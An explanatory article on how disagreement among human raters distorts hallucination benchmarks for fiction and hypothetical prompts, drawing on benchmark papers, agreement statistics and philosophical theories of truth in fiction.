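# How annotator disagreement distorts hallucination benchmarks for creative and hypothetical prompts

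## What hallucination benchmarks measure and where human labels come in

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that no source supports. A hallucination benchmark is a shared test with a set of prompts, a rule for marking a model's replies, and a score for comparing systems. The score nearly always depends on people, called raters or annotators, who read text and label it.

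Raters can easily label an answer about the capital of France, but fiction is harder. Suppose a user asks for a short story about Marie Curie's first winter in Paris, and the model writes that Curie arrived in 1891, enrolled at the Sorbonne and sold her mother's ring to buy coal. The year and the university are right, but the model made up the ring. One rater accepts the ring because the user asked for a story, and stories include made-up details. Another marks it as a hallucination because Curie was a real person, the detail appears next to two true ones, and a reader could easily take it for biography. Neither rater has misread anything. If the benchmark's builders keep only one label per item, they discard one of these judgments, and the score depends on which one they keep.

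### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Whether the ring is an error depends on the standard used. Factual correctness means making no false statements about the real world, while faithfulness means being supported by a particular text, such as an article the model had to summarise.

A summary can easily be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London. One system's summary put the election in 2016, which is correct but unfaithful because the article never mentioned the year.

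They then had three trained raters check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. For the best of the four systems, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, while 34.7% were faithful or factually correct, so the choice of standard alone is worth almost eight points. The BBC journalists' own summaries did no better: 76.9% of them contained something that the article did not support. That isn't a scandal. The summaries are introductory sentences, and journalists often put true facts in them that the rest of the article leaves out. But it does make "76.9% hallucinated" a meaningless figure until somebody names the standard. (The count is also a cautious one. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three raters marked at least one of the same words, so a split among raters went in the writer's favour.)

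Maynez and colleagues also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which distort what the source contains, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. One summary made an intrinsic error by calling Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article described Khan only as Goldsmith's likely rival. The added "2016" is extrinsic because it was not in the article. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines the two types more simply as contradicting the source and adding to it.

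Usage isn't settled, though. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "extrinsic" for conflicts with a model's training data and classifies content that the input doesn't support as "intrinsic". Under these definitions, "2016" plausibly changes category. Two benchmarks can therefore both report an extrinsic hallucination rate but count different things.

Made-up details in a story are usually missing from any record rather than contradicted by one. Maynez and colleagues contrast summarising with open-ended writing, which "requires the model to hallucinate text". Alansari and Luqman concede a "gray zone" between hallucination and creativity, and try to divide it by intention, since creativity is deliberate and hallucination typically isn't. This doesn't help raters much, because they see only the prompt and the text and have to guess the intention. The claims in a story can't be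 called true or false until someone chooses what to check them against, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) calls the "reference world".

### From prompt to ranking

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the usual steps in a hallucination benchmark, although it contains no fiction. It starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model under test answers, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources.

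Outside programming, another model then breaks the answers into claims, meaning single statements that can be true or false on their own, and the researchers sample five per answer. A judge model, which is a language model doing a rater's job, looks up the cited source and reads it. The claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. After that it's arithmetic:

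$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims checked}}$$

The benchmark ranks models by their average over the four subjects. Among models from around the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search ranked best at 30.2%, and GPT-5-nano ranked worst at 85.1%.

A hallucination rate depends heavily on whether the benchmark counts claims or whole answers. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues mark whole answers for programming, so one bad function call makes the entire answer count as hallucinated. The overall average combines this answer-level rate with three claim-level rates. If ten answers contain five claims each, and six of the answers have exactly one bad claim, the rate is 6/50, or 12%, by claim and 6/10, or 60%, by answer. For a story with thirty claims, marking one contested claim as a hallucination gives a rate of about 3% by claim and 100% by answer.

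Human labels enter this process indirectly, as the main check on the judge model, which labelled up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Their consensus became the gold label, the single label that a benchmark treats as correct for an item, and the judge matched it 87.9% of the time.

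People also write the judge's instructions. A rubric printed in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) requires that a hallucination-free answer "Not add speculative or imagined details". That's reasonable for the rubric's intended use, which is judging answers that must stick to a supplied text. Anyone who reused it on the Curie story would be deciding in advance that the ring counts as a hallucination.

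### Scoring a model and scoring a detector

*HalluHard* ranks models that generate text. Other benchmarks rank detectors, which read a finished text and predict whether it contains a hallucination. Detectors are scored on whether their predictions match the gold label, so a doubtful label affects them differently. If the gold label for the Curie story is "hallucination", the model that wrote it gets a worse hallucination rate, and a detector that didn't flag the ring is marked wrong. If the label is reversed, the story no longer counts against the model, and a detector that flagged the ring is marked wrong instead.

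*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-used test of hallucination detection with 35,000 samples. For 30,000 of them, the researchers instructed ChatGPT to write wrong answers, dialogue replies and summaries, so the label follows from the instruction without a human rater. People labelled the other 5,000, which are ordinary ChatGPT responses. The documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, lists HaluEval as a yes/no test with 30,000 samples. That count matches the machine-made part alone, although the documentation also mentions human-annotated samples.

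On the human-labelled part, plain accuracy turns out to be a poor guide. Raters found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses, so a "detector" that always answers no would be right 80.5% of the time. Li and colleagues give ChatGPT 79.44%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, got 80.42%, which looks a lot like a model that says no to nearly everything, and the open model Vicuna got 19.48%, which is about what constant yeses would earn. (Another table in the same paper has ChatGPT at 86.22% on what appears to be the same set, so these figures deserve some caution anyway.)

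### How HaluEval got its human labels

HaluEval is an older benchmark, but Li and colleagues describe its labelling in detail. They started with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions. They had ChatGPT answer each one three times and kept the 5,000 with the least similar answers, reasoning that a model that keeps changing its answer is probably making things up. Three raters labelled each response yes or no for hallucinated information and marked the hallucinated words. The majority vote became the gold label.

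Li and colleagues chose the thirty raters from a larger pool by giving candidates some test examples and keeping the people whose labels agreed best with the researchers' own. This is a sensible way to exclude careless raters, but if any of the test examples were stories, it would also have excluded careful raters who read fiction differently from the researchers.

Raters could answer yes if the content was unverifiable, non-factual or irrelevant. Taken literally, "unverifiable" includes fiction, since a search can't confirm that Curie sold a ring, or that a dragon sleeps under the harbour in a bedtime story. "Irrelevant" is the only ground that refers to the prompt, and it can only add a yes. No rule clears a response because the user asked for invention. Most raters would presumably accept the dragon anyway, but they would be relying on common sense rather than the definition, and on that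 basis they could disagree about the ring. By contrast, the judge used by Fan and colleagues only evaluates claims that come with a citation, so it leaves out uncited inventions that these raters could mark as hallucinations.

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. They found that one of the main ways definitions differ is whether a statement must contradict something to count as a hallucination or only be impossible to verify, and that the studies were generally vague on this point. One set of instructions defined its clean score as "no stuff that is not factual". Only six of the evaluations gave raters examples.

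HaluEval's queries very probably include requests for fiction. Li and colleagues list "story" among the five most common topics in the queries and responses, though it would also cover questions about existing stories. The selection step may have favoured creative requests, since three stories from one prompt will differ more than three answers about the boiling point of water. Li and colleagues don't break the labels down by kind of request, so we don't know how raters labelled the stories. The topics they name for hallucinated responses include language, climate and technology, but not stories. This might be weak evidence that raters mostly didn't mark fiction as hallucination, or stories might be missing only because the list was short.

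### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters chose the same label, flatters the raters whenever one label is rare. Take 100 responses (the numbers are invented). Each rater marks ten as hallucinated, and they coincide on five. They therefore agree on 5 yeses and 85 noes, 90% in all. But two people handing out ten yeses each at random would also agree a lot: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time on yes and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on no, 0.82 altogether. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

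$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters each marked 50 of 100 responses as hallucinated and agreed on 90 of the 100, kappa would be 0.80.

The 92.5% in *HalluHard* is raw agreement. It corresponds to a kappa of 0.85 if each student marked half of the claims as unsupported, and 0.58 if each marked nine in ten.

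Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 invented responses, alpha is about 0.45, practically the same as kappa. Alpha is useful because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a five-point scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

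Schmidtová and colleagues found no annotator agreement figure in 27 of the 64 evaluations they reviewed. Only two evaluations reported low agreement, possibly because researchers with low figures left them out. Schmidtová and colleagues also warn against treating low agreement as a sign of bad work, since it can reflect a subjective task.

Li and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811 for HaluEval, which they call perfect agreement. This statistic measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance, and it can be used to estimate roughly how many votes were split. If individual raters said yes about as often as the majority did, 19.5% of the time, then chance agreement is 0.195² + 0.805² ≈ 0.69, and a kappa of 0.811 implies an average agreement between pairs of raters of about 0.94. In a two-to-one vote, only one of the three pairs agrees, so each split vote lowers the agreement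 on that response by two thirds. The 0.06 gap from full agreement therefore corresponds to split votes on about 9% of responses, or some 450 of the 5,000.

The 450 splits are nearly half as many as the 977 yeses. Kappa is a single figure for the whole set, so a value of 0.811 doesn't show whether the splits are spread evenly across topics or concentrated in the stories.

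## How a prompt decides whether an invented claim is an error

Whether Marie Curie's ring is a hallucination depends on the reference world the rater checks it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which Emmy Liu, Varun Gangal and colleagues first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, turns this into a formal definition. They argue that the designers of every benchmark already make three choices, usually without writing them down.

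The reference world, W, can be a news article, a database, or the rules and current position of a chess game. Formally, it has a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier dialogue), and rules about which combinations can occur. The view, V, is the part of that world available to the model when it answers. The conflict policy, P, ranks sources that disagree, for instance by putting a supplied document above general knowledge.

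Once a benchmark has a W and a P, a truth function gives every claim *c* in the answer to a prompt *x* one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true},\ \text{false},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output *y*, then

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{at least one } c \in C(y) \text{ has } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

One false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, so the label applies to the answer rather than to each claim. A claim labelled "unknown" doesn't count as false. A false claim counts even when V lets the model see nothing of W. In one example, a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. This is a hallucination because the winner was Jon Fosse.

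### Holmes and Freedonia

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. The reply is true of the real world, but it contradicts the passage, so it counts as a hallucination when judged against the passage. They expect summarisation researchers to object to the reply and researchers who study general question answering to accept it.

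This problem is older than language models. *Telling the Tale*, a philosophy paper from 1978 that went online in 2020, gives the example of the statement that Holmes lived on Baker Street. The right answer is "true" on a general knowledge test, but "no" when a naive tourist near the Underground station asks whether it's true. The listener has to work out from the occasion whether the statement is about the fictional world or the real one.

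In the Freedonia case, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a Wikipedia text describing Freedonia as a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. P ranks retrieved documents above both the model's memory and the user's message, so Liu and colleagues label the claims about the capital and its location false and the population claim unknown, and they count the output as a hallucination.

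The "unknown" is odd, though. They explain it by saying that nobody knows Freedonia's population in the fictional world, but they judged the capital against the real world, where Freedonia doesn't exist and so has no capital. By that standard, it doesn't have two million inhabitants either. The switch from reality to the film doesn't change their verdict, but in a benchmark that counts claims, judging the population against reality too would raise the hallucination rate from two thirds to 100%. If this inconsistency can occur in a three-claim example written to illustrate the definition, it will presumably also occur when raters work through whole stories.

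### Example A: a village without clocks

Suppose a user asks for a newspaper-style feature about a village that bans clocks, and the model's feature includes these claims:

- Odile Ferrand, the mayor of Sainte-Orelle in eastern France, banned clocks there in 2009.
- France put the whole country on Paris time in 1891.
- The ten-hour day of the French Revolution lasted until 1806.
- The historian Jacques Le Goff called the ban "the first sensible law since Charlemagne".

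The village and the mayor are made up. France did adopt Paris time by law in 1891. The ten-hour day was also real, but the date is wrong. The government suspended the ten-hour day in 1795, while the revolutionary calendar survived until 1806. Le Goff was a real historian who wrote about time in the Middle Ages, but the quotation is invented.

| Claim | Only the real world counts | The story wins everywhere | The story wins only about the village |
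|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's ban | false | true | true |
| Paris time | true | true | true |
| Ten-hour day | false | true | false |
| Le Goff's remark | false | true | false |

If annotators judge claims only against the real world, three of the four claims are false, and the model loses points for doing what the user wanted. If they judge every claim against the story, almost the only possible errors are departing from the prompt and contradicting the story, because the model's own text defines the world. Alansari and Luqman list failure to follow the user's instruction as a type of hallucination, so a feature about a village that bans bicycles would still count as an error.

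The two right-hand columns have the same W, the story plus the real world, and differ only in P. Many raters would probably choose something like the last column, but its wording doesn't quite settle whether the quotation is an error. Le Goff's remark is about the village, so one rater could treat it as part of what the prompt allowed. Another could say that the prompt let the model invent the village but not a remark by Le Goff.

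### Which facts carry over into a story

The philosopher David Lewis addressed a version of this problem in *Truth in fiction* (1978). He read "Holmes lived on Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived on Baker Street". The longer sentence is true if, among the worlds where somebody tells the stories as known fact, Holmes lived on Baker Street in those that differ least from a baseline. *Fiction* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the two baselines that Lewis considered, which are the actual world (Analysis 1) and the set of beliefs that nearly everyone in the author's community openly shared (Analysis 2).

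Either way, Holmes has a liver, although Conan Doyle never mentions one, because a world where Holmes lacked a liver would differ from the baseline for no reason. But Analysis 1 counts too many claims as true in the stories. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs at the battle of Austerlitz, then under Analysis 1 that is also true in the Holmes stories.

The snake in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" is a harder case. Holmes concludes that it reached its victim by way of a bell-rope. Readers have often taken it for a Russell's viper, but as Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains, this viper isn't a constrictor and couldn't have climbed the rope. Lewis noted a possible solution: Conan Doyle never quite confirms Holmes's theory, so Holmes may have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this, arguing that Conan Doyle's ignorance of an obscure fact about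 snakes shouldn't change what happens in the story. Analysis 2 gives the entry's preferred result, that the snake climbed the rope, because the story's readers shared no belief that it couldn't. But Analysis 2 also has the strange result that God exists in a Victorian novel that never touches on religion, because Victorian England openly believed in God.

A benchmark rule modelled on Analysis 2 would excuse an error in a story if few people knew it was an error. That's sensible for reading Conan Doyle, but it seems backwards for measuring hallucination, because obscure errors are the ones readers can't catch. It's also unclear whether a language model's "community" would be the user's, the developer's, or that of everyone whose text went into the training data.

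Neither analysis makes the ten-hour day an error inside the clock feature. The feature states the date outright, so the date is right in any world where somebody tells the story as known fact. The case for calling it an error comes from *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), where Lewis describes storytelling as a cooperative game in which authors pretend to pass on information and readers pretend to learn it. Authors and readers can also share an understanding that the fiction will be true to life on general questions, and sometimes on particular ones. Fiction can then spread error, because the author is either mistaken or exploiting readers' trust in that understanding. A user who asks for a newspaper-style feature might well expect the historical background to be right, but the prompt doesn't mention this, so raters have to guess whether such an understanding exists.

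Lewis also considers stories that contradict themselves. Watson has a single wound, but it is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. Lewis's preferred solution is to accept both locations as true in the stories while denying that Watson was wounded in both. A benchmark that followed this solution but checked one claim at a time would miss the contradiction. If the clock feature dated the ban to 2009 and later to 2011, each date would pass on its own.

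Other philosophers have proposed different carry-over rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kendall Walton formulated two principles close to Lewis's analyses but regarded them as rules of thumb, and doubted that any single principle covers how people read. Genre is one reason for doubt. In a typical zombie story, zombies stumble rather than run even if the author never mentions it, and neither real-world facts nor shared beliefs about the real world seem to explain why. Stacie Friend assumes that everything really true is also true in the fiction unless the work excludes it. Four decades after Lewis's paper, Badura and Berto were still repairing Analysis 2 in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, by treating readers as people who revise their beliefs in make-believe. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose a rule themselves, because philosophers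 haven't settled on one.

### Telling a story and stating a fact

Carry-over concerns what is true inside the story, but raters also have to decide whether a sentence belongs to the story at all. Novels contain many sentences that their writers seriously mean, although John Searle held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that fiction writers only pretend to assert things. Gregory Currie has called most works of fiction "a patchwork of fiction-making and assertion", and the sentence about Paris time could easily be one of the assertions.

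Readers can't identify those pieces by style, because no feature of wording seems to be unique to fiction, and the clock feature is supposed to look like news. In 1980 the journalist Janet Cooke wrote "Jimmy's World" for the *Washington Post*. Much of it was made up, and Cooke later returned the Pulitzer Prize it had won. A newspaper that printed the clock feature as a report would commit the same sort of fraud, even though the same words satisfied the user who asked for them.

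Searle located the difference in the author's intentions, which doesn't help with a language model. Walton's account adapts better. For Walton, a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, and a rater can usually infer that function from the prompt. But someone who comes across the feature without the prompt can't know that Le Goff's remark was part of a game, so a rater who has that reader in mind has a decent reason to mark the remark as an error.

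### Example B: if gravity doubled

Hypothetical questions raise the same carry-over problem. Lewis's theory of fiction was once a section of the book *Counterfactuals* (1973), according to the University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month October 2018* (2018).

Liu and colleagues mention the question of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled as one that looking up documents won't solve, since the model has to infer the answer. Suppose a model replies with three claims:

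- Every bird would weigh twice as much, so its wings would need to produce twice the lift.
- To get that lift, a bird would have to fly about 41% faster.
- In a 2017 study, Halloran and Voss kept starlings in the air for eleven minutes under doubled gravity.

The study is an invention. The claim about lift is a sound inference, because a bird in steady level flight needs lift equal to its weight:

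$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L = m g$$

Here ρ is the air density, *v* the bird's speed, *S* its wing area, $C_L$ a measure of how much lift the wing gets from the air flowing past it, and *mg* the bird's weight. If *g* doubles and only the speed changes in response, v² must double, so *v* rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, which is the 41% increase.

But air has weight too. The same atmosphere would press down twice as hard, which at an unchanged temperature would make the air near the ground about twice as dense. Both sides of the equation then double, and the bird can fly at its old speed. (It still has to work harder. If drag rises in step with lift, flying takes about twice the power in the denser air and about 2.8 times the power in today's air.)

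| Claim | Gravity as it is | Gravity doubled, same air | Gravity doubled, denser air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the weight and lift | false | true | true |
| 41% faster | false | true | false |
| Starling study | false | false | false |

Carelessly breaking a response into claims produces the "gravity as it is" column. If a judge model extracts "birds need twice the lift" and drops the "if", a sound inference becomes a false claim about ordinary birds. Liu and colleagues warn about a similar mistake, turning "X is likely true" into "X is true". Their definition would exclude a vague hedge such as "small birds would probably manage", unless the model attached a testable figure to it.

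Careful people can disagree about the 41% because the question gives no reason to prefer either assumption about the air. Keeping today's air preserves more of present conditions, while letting it thicken preserves more of the physics. The starling study is false in all three columns because the user supposed a change in gravity, not in what researchers did in 2017. Yet it looks like the best-supported claim because it comes with names and a date.

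### A supposition is not a false premise

A good answer to "If gravity doubled, could birds still fly?" works out what would follow. "Now that gravity has doubled, can birds still fly?" involves the same physics, but a good answer starts by pointing out that gravity hasn't doubled. An answer should therefore accept an open supposition throughout, even when it contradicts the facts, but correct a false premise.

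The Freedonia question seems to contain a false premise, since the user states that the country is on the east coast. But a user writing a sequel to *Duck Soup* could type the same words and be happy with the invented name Freedstadt.

Some questions specify whether they are about the real world or a fictional one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods, and one asks for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, recommended inviting the vampire in and staking it. Another question asks for the function of a monkey's paw, and GPT-3 called it a talisman that grants wishes. Lin and colleagues marked both answers false. The phrase "in real life" makes the vampire verdict hard to dispute, but nothing in the monkey's paw question rules out an answer based on the well-known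 horror story, except perhaps the dry word "function".

### The rules that benchmarks adopt

In *TruthfulQA* a claim is true only if it is literally true of the real world. Lin and colleagues count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false, because it holds only within a belief system, and they treat claims that hold only in fiction the same way. A model can still talk about fiction by labelling it. Their human participant, asked what ugly ducklings become when they grow up, answered that in the fictional Hans Christian Andersen tale the duckling becomes a swan. That counts as true, for the reason Lewis gave: with "in the tale" in front, the sentence is a fact about the real world. (Their automated judge marked it false anyway.)

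Under this rule, the mayor of Sainte-Orelle counts as a falsehood unless the model keeps adding "in this story", which would ruin the feature. But Lin and colleagues designed the rule for short factual questions and state that the benchmark doesn't cover long-form writing. They also report results separately for fiction, proverbs, myths and subjective questions, where they think wrong answers are very unlikely to fool anyone.

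*FaithEval*, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues released in 2024, puts the supplied passage ahead of world knowledge, the opposite of *TruthfulQA*. It contains 4,992 pairs of questions and passages, according to *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a testing platform that includes it. Some passages lack the answer, and the model should reply with something like "unknown". Others contain conflicting documents, and the model should report the conflict. The rest contradict common sense or world knowledge, and the model should follow them anyway. Bang and colleagues note that models often fall back on common sense in these counterfactual cases. If a passage said that gravity had doubled and the model gave a bird its ordinary weight, the answer would be wrong under *FaithEval*'s rule but right under *TruthfulQA*'s.

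*FaithEval* rewards models for accepting a premise, but its scoring checks only for the expected answer, so it offers little guidance on how much a model may add. The clock feature consists almost entirely of additions, and rules about additions vary widely. A judge prompt printed in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) fails any answer that adds information beyond the supplied context. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, allows more. It defines a reasoning step as faithful if the texts directly support its claims or if the claims follow from the texts by valid deduction.

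If the context contains the supposition about gravity and the lift equation, "twice the lift" passes under the *GRACE* definition. Under the *Reasoning's Razor* prompt, the result depends on whether the judge considers a conclusion to be new information. The starling study fails under both rules. The mayor also fails under both, because nothing in the supplied text states or implies that there is one.

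Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, define hallucination more strictly still. They count a statement without qualifying language as a hallucination if a capable expert judges it incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified, and "unverified" includes failing to cite a source. Read literally, this definition covers the sound inference about lift, which cites nothing, and everything Le Goff and the mayor do in the clock feature. Liu and colleagues would label a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown" and leave it out of the verdict. The stricter rule would be a poor one for bedtime stories, but it makes sense for voting procedures and medical diagnosis, which Norman and colleagues study, because people may act on an unsupported answer.

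Benchmark builders can also avoid the problem by leaving out creative prompts, as *HalluHard* in effect does. This makes its scores easier to interpret, but they don't measure how a model behaves when a prompt allows it to invent things.

### Who chooses the conflict policy

Liu and colleagues want every benchmark to publish its W, V and P, and recommend giving P to the model as well. They single out HaluEval as having some cases that stay ambiguous because neither the reference world nor the model's view of it is clear enough. Their companion benchmark, HalluWorld, uses worlds that they can specify completely, such as chess positions, but no one can do that for an open-ended story.

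They concede that conflict policies "may also be subjective when sources disagree", and that a task need not have one correct order of precedence. They also leave benchmark builders to decide how to break an output into claims. The concession about conflict policies is a large one for creative prompts, because nearly all the disagreement over the clock feature is about P. One builder could decide that the story takes precedence on anything to do with the village, while another could decide that real people may only be given words they actually said. Both could publish their policies in full and apply them consistently, and Le Goff's remark would still be acceptable in one benchmark and a hallucination in the other.

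## Why careful raters give different answers

Five raters can split three to two over Le Goff's remark even when the benchmark publishes its conflict policy. The split doesn't show whether anyone made a mistake. One rater may have misread a line, another may never have heard of Le Goff, and a third may know who he was and think the joke harmless. Benchmark builders need to know which of these happened because each calls for a different remedy.

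### Five causes of a split vote

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. They divide the error in a label into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item *j*, $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of rater *i*, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever goes wrong on occasion *t*. One of their imaginary raters correctly marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true, then marks it false the next time, a **slip** perhaps caused by tiredness. Misreading 1891 as 1981 when checking Paris time in the clock feature would also be a slip, and so would overlooking the "if" in the gravity answer. Slips tend to disappear when the rater looks again, and a larger panel usually outvotes them.

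**Missing knowledge** causes more persistent errors. Another imaginary rater has no medical training and marks a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as false every time. In the clock feature, a rater who vaguely remembers that the revolutionary calendar ended in 1806 could easily accept the same date for the ten-hour day. Labels for Le Goff's remark are harder to diagnose. A rater who assumes that Le Goff is as fictional as the mayor will accept the remark, and so will a rater who knows he was real but thinks the prompt allowed the joke. Only the first rater would be likely to change the label after checking an encyclopaedia.

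Raters' background knowledge can also cause disagreement. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and untrained online workers what relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said only that a physician had been the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as saying that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true. The online workers read the sentence more literally and did not mark it that way, which is the correct answer under a faithfulness standard.

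An **ambiguous prompt** leaves out information that raters need. The gravity question leaves open what happens to the air, and the request for a newspaper-style feature leaves open whether the background has to be accurate. The user could settle either question with a short message, but raters can't ask, so they decide for themselves.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, study a similar problem in arguments that leave a step unstated. In one tweet, the writer refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies, and the reader has to supply the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. Readers often disagree about whether a tweet leaves out a premise. Permission to invent is often unstated too, but this is only an analogy, since the raters were judging arguments rather than stories.

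Raters who understand a text in the same way can still disagree because of a **vague category boundary**. Aroyo and Welty's raters read that patients given a certain contrast agent showed signs of a tissue disease. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect", and Aroyo and Welty thought both readings reasonable. Hallucination labels can be just as vague. In an example from Chew and colleagues, one imaginary rater calls the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression "unverifiable", and the other calls it "false". Two raters who search for the starling study and find nothing could disagree in the same way. For the clock feature, raters could disagree about whether a remark by a real historian counts as being "about the village". The user can't settle these questions, but the benchmark's builders can by defining the labels more precisely.

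Finally, raters can differ in their **values**, even when they all know that Le Goff never made the remark and agree on what the user wanted. One rater might think mainly of the user, who asked for an amusing feature and got one. Another might see serious harm in a stranger skimming the feature and believing that Le Goff made the remark. In the gravity answer, one rater might condemn the 41% because a student could copy it without noticing the unstated assumption about the air, while another might see an ordinary simplification.

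Raters can agree on some judgments about a text and disagree on others. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people judge which values social media posts expressed. For a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, every rater found strong concern for others and no appeal to tradition, but they disagreed substantially about whether it expressed humility.

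In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call an input ambiguous if it lacks information needed for a judgment, and "polyphonic" if it allows several valid perspectives. Their example of a polyphonic input is "I hate boomers". Its meaning is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. The gravity question is ambiguous about the air. Le Goff's remark is probably both ambiguous and polyphonic, because the prompt is unclear about real people and, even if it were clarified, raters would differ over how much a false quotation matters.

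Giving raters more evidence doesn't necessarily make them agree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This closely resembles checking a claim against a source. Five raters judged each of 225 statements against a photograph's caption and then against the photograph itself. Disagreement fell on 63 statements and rose on 85, with no clear change overall. A photograph can also raise new questions, so this isn't a clean test of giving people more facts, but it suggests that adding search results to a rating task won't automatically produce consensus.

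The raters were also fairly confident when they disagreed. Their average confidence was about 4.7 out of 6 on items where they split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones. Benchmark builders therefore can't assume that the people on one side of a split were guessing.

### The perspectivist argument

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters can be informative and should be kept in data and evaluation. Aroyo and Welty made an early case for it, listing seven "myths" about human labelling, including the beliefs that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. In one of their examples, a sentence calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats" as the relation. Another sentence says that when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, and raters chose a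 mix of "treats" and "prevents". The disagreement showed that the second sentence expressed the relation less clearly, which a majority vote would have hidden.

Raters may disagree because some are careless, in which case more votes would reveal the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this idea in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), using about 500 pairs of sentences. They showed each pair to 50 online raters, who moved a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest. One model assumed a single bell curve around one true answer, while the other allowed several clusters of opinion.

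For most pairs, the extra clusters made no difference. Where they did, they usually predicted the ten unseen ratings better than the single curve, so the clusters didn't just reflect which ratings were used to fit them. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, says at least 20% of this dataset has plausible variation. Plank uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences in labels, as opposed to errors such as attention slips, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all hold.

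If new raters split the same way as earlier ones, the disagreement probably doesn't come from careless mistakes, but it could still come from missing knowledge. If three people in ten know when the ten-hour day ended, every large panel drawn from the same population will split about seven to three on the date, and the minority will be right each time. Stable disagreement is therefore good evidence that the raters differ in some lasting way, but not that both answers are defensible.

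Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to handle this variation in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Under **weak perspectivism**, researchers collect several labels per item but may still combine them into one. Under **strong perspectivism**, they keep all the labels when they train and test models. The weak standard requires so little that HaluEval arguably already meets it by taking a majority vote among three raters.

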